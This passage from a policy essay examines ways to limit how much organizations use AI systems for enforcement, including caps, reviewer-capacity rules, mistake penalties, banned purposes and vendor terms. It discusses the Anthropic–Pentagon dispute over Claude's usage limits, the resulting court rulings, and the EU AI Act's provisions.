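Public agencies could supply better figures more easily because they already keep case records. An agency could publish how many actions it took in the years before and after adopting a new tool, how many staff hours they required and how many it later reversed. It should report reversals separately for the kinds of cases it would not have pursued before adopting the tool.

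## Limits on how much an AI system may be used to do

When staff time no longer limits how often an organization acts, a limit on the AI system's use can do so instead. It can cap the number of actions, tie that number to what human reviewers can examine, charge for mistakes, or ban a purpose. It can also be a term in the supplier's contract. Organizations can get around all of these limits, but they usually leave signs when they do.

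### A cap on actions

In the example of the agency with a hundred possible cases worth $1 to $100, software cut the cost of pursuing each case from $80 to $5. Without a cap, the agency went from 20 cases to 95, and its net gain rose from $210 to $4,560. If the law limits it to 20 cases, it can pick the 20 most valuable and gain $1,710. It then keeps about a third of the benefit of automation, and the people in the 75 less valuable cases are left alone.

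A cap on AI use gets an agency to focus on the best cases only if the agency can tell which those are and wants to pursue them. The agency might instead use up its quota on the people least likely to fight back. A cap also doesn't rise with need, so if fraud doubles, an agency at its cap has to ignore the added cases, however strong they are.

The easiest way around a cap is to make each action bigger. A geofence warrant counts as one warrant whether it covers 20 phones or 3,000. An agency can also rename the action, such as by sending "inquiries" instead of debt notices, or pass the work to a contractor with its own quota. A sign of evasion is a total that stays just under the cap while the number of people per action, or the count in a neighboring category, keeps climbing. A cap on the number of people affected is harder to evade than a cap on warrants or letters.

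### No more than reviewers can examine

Another rule would forbid an organization to act on more cases than its staff can properly check. The most it could do in a day is

N = R × T / m

where R is the number of reviewers, T is the minutes each spends reviewing per day, and m is the minutes a proper check takes.

Suppose software flags 2,000 cases a day, and ten reviewers each spend six hours a day checking them.

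| Time per case | Cases per reviewer per day | Cases ten reviewers can check | Reviewers needed for 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,080 | 10,800 | 2 |
| 3 minutes | 120 | 1,200 | 17 |
| 20 minutes | 18 | 180 | 112 |
| 2 hours | 3 | 30 | 667 |

If approving each case takes 20 minutes, the organization has to drop more than 90% of the flagged cases or hire 102 more people, but if it takes 20 seconds, the approval rule doesn't limit the organization. Requiring a person to approve every case therefore does little to limit how much an AI system is used unless the rule also sets a minimum time or standard for the check, as the rules on police approval of camera tickets showed.

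Even a required minimum time doesn't guarantee attention. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom police arrested at her home in Tennessee in July 2025 after AI linked her to a bank fraud case in North Dakota. She spent 163 days in custody before a judge dismissed the charges. Many people could have questioned the match during that time, since officers, prosecutors and jailers in two states handled her case.

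An organization can evade a review rule by rushing its reviewers, hiring unqualified ones or making approval the default on their screens. Records of review times and rejection rates would help reveal this. If an independent audit finds that 5% of the flagged cases are wrong but reviewers reject only 1%, they are approving at least four out of five errors. Inspectors could also slip cases with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

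### Paying for mistakes

A charge for each wrong action discourages weak cases without anyone having to decide the right number. If the organization must pay L for every mistake that comes to light, it will act when

b > c + q × s × L

where b, c and q are the gain, the cost and the chance of a mistake, as before, and s is the chance that somebody proves the mistake.

Suppose an action gains the organization $50 and costs $5, and each proven mistake carries a $500 penalty. If every mistake is proven, the organization will drop cases with more than a 9% chance of being wrong. If only one mistake in ten is proven, it will pursue cases with up to a 90% chance of being wrong. The penalty would then have to be $5,000 to restore the 9% threshold.

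Organizations therefore gain a lot when their mistakes are never proven. They can drop any case that somebody contests, as the Australian government did with one Robodebt claim. A company can also avoid paying for mistakes by putting the risky work in a subsidiary that has no money. Warning signs would include many cases withdrawn shortly before a hearing, or a random audit that finds far more mistakes than the organization has paid for.

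A flat fee on every action, like the one Takáts proposed for bank reports, avoids the problem of proof but also discourages good cases. Payments work least well on governments, because taxpayers bear the cost and the officials responsible may have left office by the time it is paid, and payments can't undo the harm from an action such as an airstrike.

### Banned purposes and vendors' terms

A ban on using an AI system for a particular purpose is easy to write and covers uses that no amount of review would make acceptable, but it doesn't limit how much the system is used for permitted purposes. People evade such bans mostly by giving a false or vague reason, as some police officers did for license-plate searches. They can also ask another agency to run the search. An auditor could check what share of searches have vague reasons and whether requests from outside agencies rose after the ban.

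AI vendors can also set limits by training a model to refuse some tasks, monitoring how customers use it, and forbidding certain uses in the contract. A customer that dislikes the terms can switch to another vendor or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and its developer can't switch off. The customer can also break the contract, and a vendor without access to the customer's systems will probably find out only through a leak or by asking questions.

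### Inefficiency on purpose

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that when police automate one stage of law enforcement (surveillance, analysis or action), lawmakers should keep or add a similar amount of inefficiency elsewhere in the process. For instance, if cameras detect every speeder, a person might still have to decide whether to issue each ticket.

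Their main reason is that legislators wrote most laws expecting police to catch only some offenders. In an earlier experiment, the researchers found that a fully automated system could give a typical driver more than 500 speeding tickets during a one-hour commute. At most two police cars watched that route on any day, and often none did. At San Francisco's minimum camera fine of $50, the fines for that trip would total more than $25,000, which no legislature can have intended.

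A second reason is that people can take account of circumstances, such as when a driver is rushing someone to a hospital. Hartzog and colleagues also argue that societies sometimes need people to be able to break unjust laws, as Martin Luther King Jr. did.

Three measures can keep law enforcement inefficient. A person can stay involved in each decision. The law can leave people free to take countermeasures, such as encrypting their messages. A legal or technical "governor" can hold the system below its full capacity. The law already limits wiretaps in this way, since phone companies could technically let police listen to far more calls than it allows.

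Paul Ohm and Jonathan Frankle show in *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018) that engineers already build slowness into systems on purpose. The stock exchange IEX, for example, sends orders through 38 miles of coiled cable. The resulting 350-microsecond delay makes no difference to ordinary investors, but it removes an advantage of very fast traders.

A small delay can also limit volume. If each license-plate search took a minute and an agency could run only one at a time, an officer looking for a stolen car would hardly notice the delay, but looking up a million plates would take almost two years. The limit would have to apply to the whole agency, because an agency could get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts.

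Deciding how much inefficiency to keep is the hard part. Hartzog and colleagues say it should be proportional to the automation, but the two have no obvious common unit. For example, tracking a car by GPS costs about 770 times less than following it with five cars, but it is unclear what making an arrest 770 times harder would mean. The tenfold cost rule for police tracking at least sets a number, though an arbitrary one.

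### The case against limits set by staffing

Critics can reply that a shortage of staff was never a good safeguard. A city hires police based on its budget, not on how much enforcement would be just. Two people who commit the same offense can get different treatment because one was caught on a busy night.

When staff are scarce, they also have to choose whom to pursue and whom to help, and people with influence can more easily sway those choices. A police officer may let a friend off with a warning, while a traffic camera treats friends and strangers alike. Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can reduce bias in enforcement by making decisions more consistent.

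Victims also lose out when crimes go undetected, and *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) points out that many communities suffer from low rates of crime detection. It discusses digital searches that can withhold information from police until it is very likely that a particular person committed the crime. It expects these searches to spread because they would catch more criminals, but warns that they endanger society because they detect crime too well.

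These critics are right that the old level of enforcement was not necessarily correct. Speed cameras prevent injuries that a few officers with radar guns would not. But this doesn't mean that organizations should enforce rules as much as the software allows.

Legislators could also lower the penalty instead of keeping enforcement inefficient. If police catch one speeding violation in 100,000 and the fine is $200, the average cost per violation is a fifth of a cent. If a system caught every violation, a fine of that size would collect the same total from drivers. This approach works much better for traffic enforcement than for surveillance, which intrudes on people whether or not anyone is punished.

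### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known test of a vendor's limit is the dispute between Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War. Most of the facts below come from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic.

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for tasks such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

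In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

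Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that it was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

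His example was that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". Without AI, labor limits this kind of surveillance. If an analyst needed eight hours to assemble one person's records, doing it for a million people would take about 4,000 analysts a full year. Hardly any agency could afford that, so lawmakers had little reason to forbid it.

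The claim that the law is merely late is the weak point in the argument. Amodei says these purchases had already drawn opposition from both parties in Congress, so at least some legislators knew about them, yet the purchases were still legal. Congress may have been slow to act, or most members may have been content to allow them.

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The Pentagon finalized the designation on March 3, yet the next day one of its senior officials emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

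### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Judge Lin sided with Anthropic in a preliminary ruling on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case.

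Lin's final ruling came on August 27. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | District court, August 27 | Appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Could Anthropic's control of Claude endanger operations? | No evidence; it has no access to Claude once the Pentagon installs it | Yes; restrictions built into Claude had already blocked some government tasks |
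| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

The courts disagreed partly because the laws differ, and it is easier to show a risk from "any person" than from an adversary. They also read some of the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit said a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

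This episode shows that a vendor can have little power to enforce limits on how a customer uses its AI system. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its terms on the Pentagon and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Asking questions was one of the few ways Anthropic could have learned of a breach, and the Pentagon then cited a question as evidence that the company was a risk.

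On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this prediction on only three major cases since 2018.

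Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and Hegseth said that others had never raised such concerns.

### A company or a legislature?

The government's supporters argue that elected officials should decide how the military uses lawful tools. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders can't be sure what the supplier will allow. A Pentagon official said in court papers that Anthropic had proposed a real-time phone call to approve any exception to its limits. Waiting for that approval could delay the military's response to a missile attack.

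Anthropic's supporters reply that the Pentagon knew the terms and can buy from someone else. The designation was also far harsher than ending a contract. Lin cited unrebutted evidence that the government's measures together could cost Anthropic several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. CCIA, a tech industry group, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

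Anthropic's case is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A developer knows better than most legislators how often its model makes mistakes, just as an aircraft manufacturer knows how fast its plane can safely fly. Whether a democracy should combine everyone's records is mainly a question of values, on which a company has no special authority. A law would also bind every vendor, cover models the government builds itself, and remain in force if a company changed its mind.

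But leaving the matter entirely to legislators means allowing the practice until they act. The government is also the customer, so it has an interest in keeping the law permissive. Refusal by several vendors can be a useful stopgap, but one vendor's refusal does little if a competitor takes the contract.

Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance and fully autonomous warfare, did not restrict the number of airstrikes. A commander who approved 1,000 targets a day would not have been conducting fully autonomous warfare. US forces used Claude in the Iran war while the dispute continued. The word "mass" in the surveillance limit refers to volume, but Amodei's statement doesn't specify how much surveillance counts as mass surveillance.

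### What the EU AI Act does

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans the use of AI for some purposes and requires safeguards for others that it classes as high-risk.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has generally forbidden police to use live face recognition in public places. They may still use it to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent imminent threats to life or of terrorism, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority, and each use must be limited in time, area and the people sought. The Act also bans predicting, solely from a personality profile, that someone will commit a crime, and building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.

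The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk many of the systems that help authorities investigate crimes or decide who gets public benefits. Organizations that use high-risk systems must assign trained people with the authority to oversee them. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote face recognition system, two people must separately confirm it, although national or EU law can exempt police if it considers this requirement disproportionate. If ten reviewers each spend six hours a day on checks that take 20 minutes, a two-person rule cuts their output from 180 cases a day to 90.

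These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as policing and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Even after those dates, the Act would not cover several cases in this history. It excludes systems used solely for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a European version of Maven. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which probably describes Robodebt's income averaging.

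The Act does not limit how many searches or decisions any AI system may make, or how many people it may be used on. An agency that meets all the requirements can use a high-risk system as often as it likes. The required human oversight may slow the agency down, but the Act does not specify how long a check should take.

Laws that do limit volume are much narrower and were not written with AI in mind. California caps the number of speed-camera locations in San Francisco, but not the number of fines per camera. The US seven-call rule comes closer to limiting volume because it counts calls, but it doesn't limit how many debtors a collector may call.
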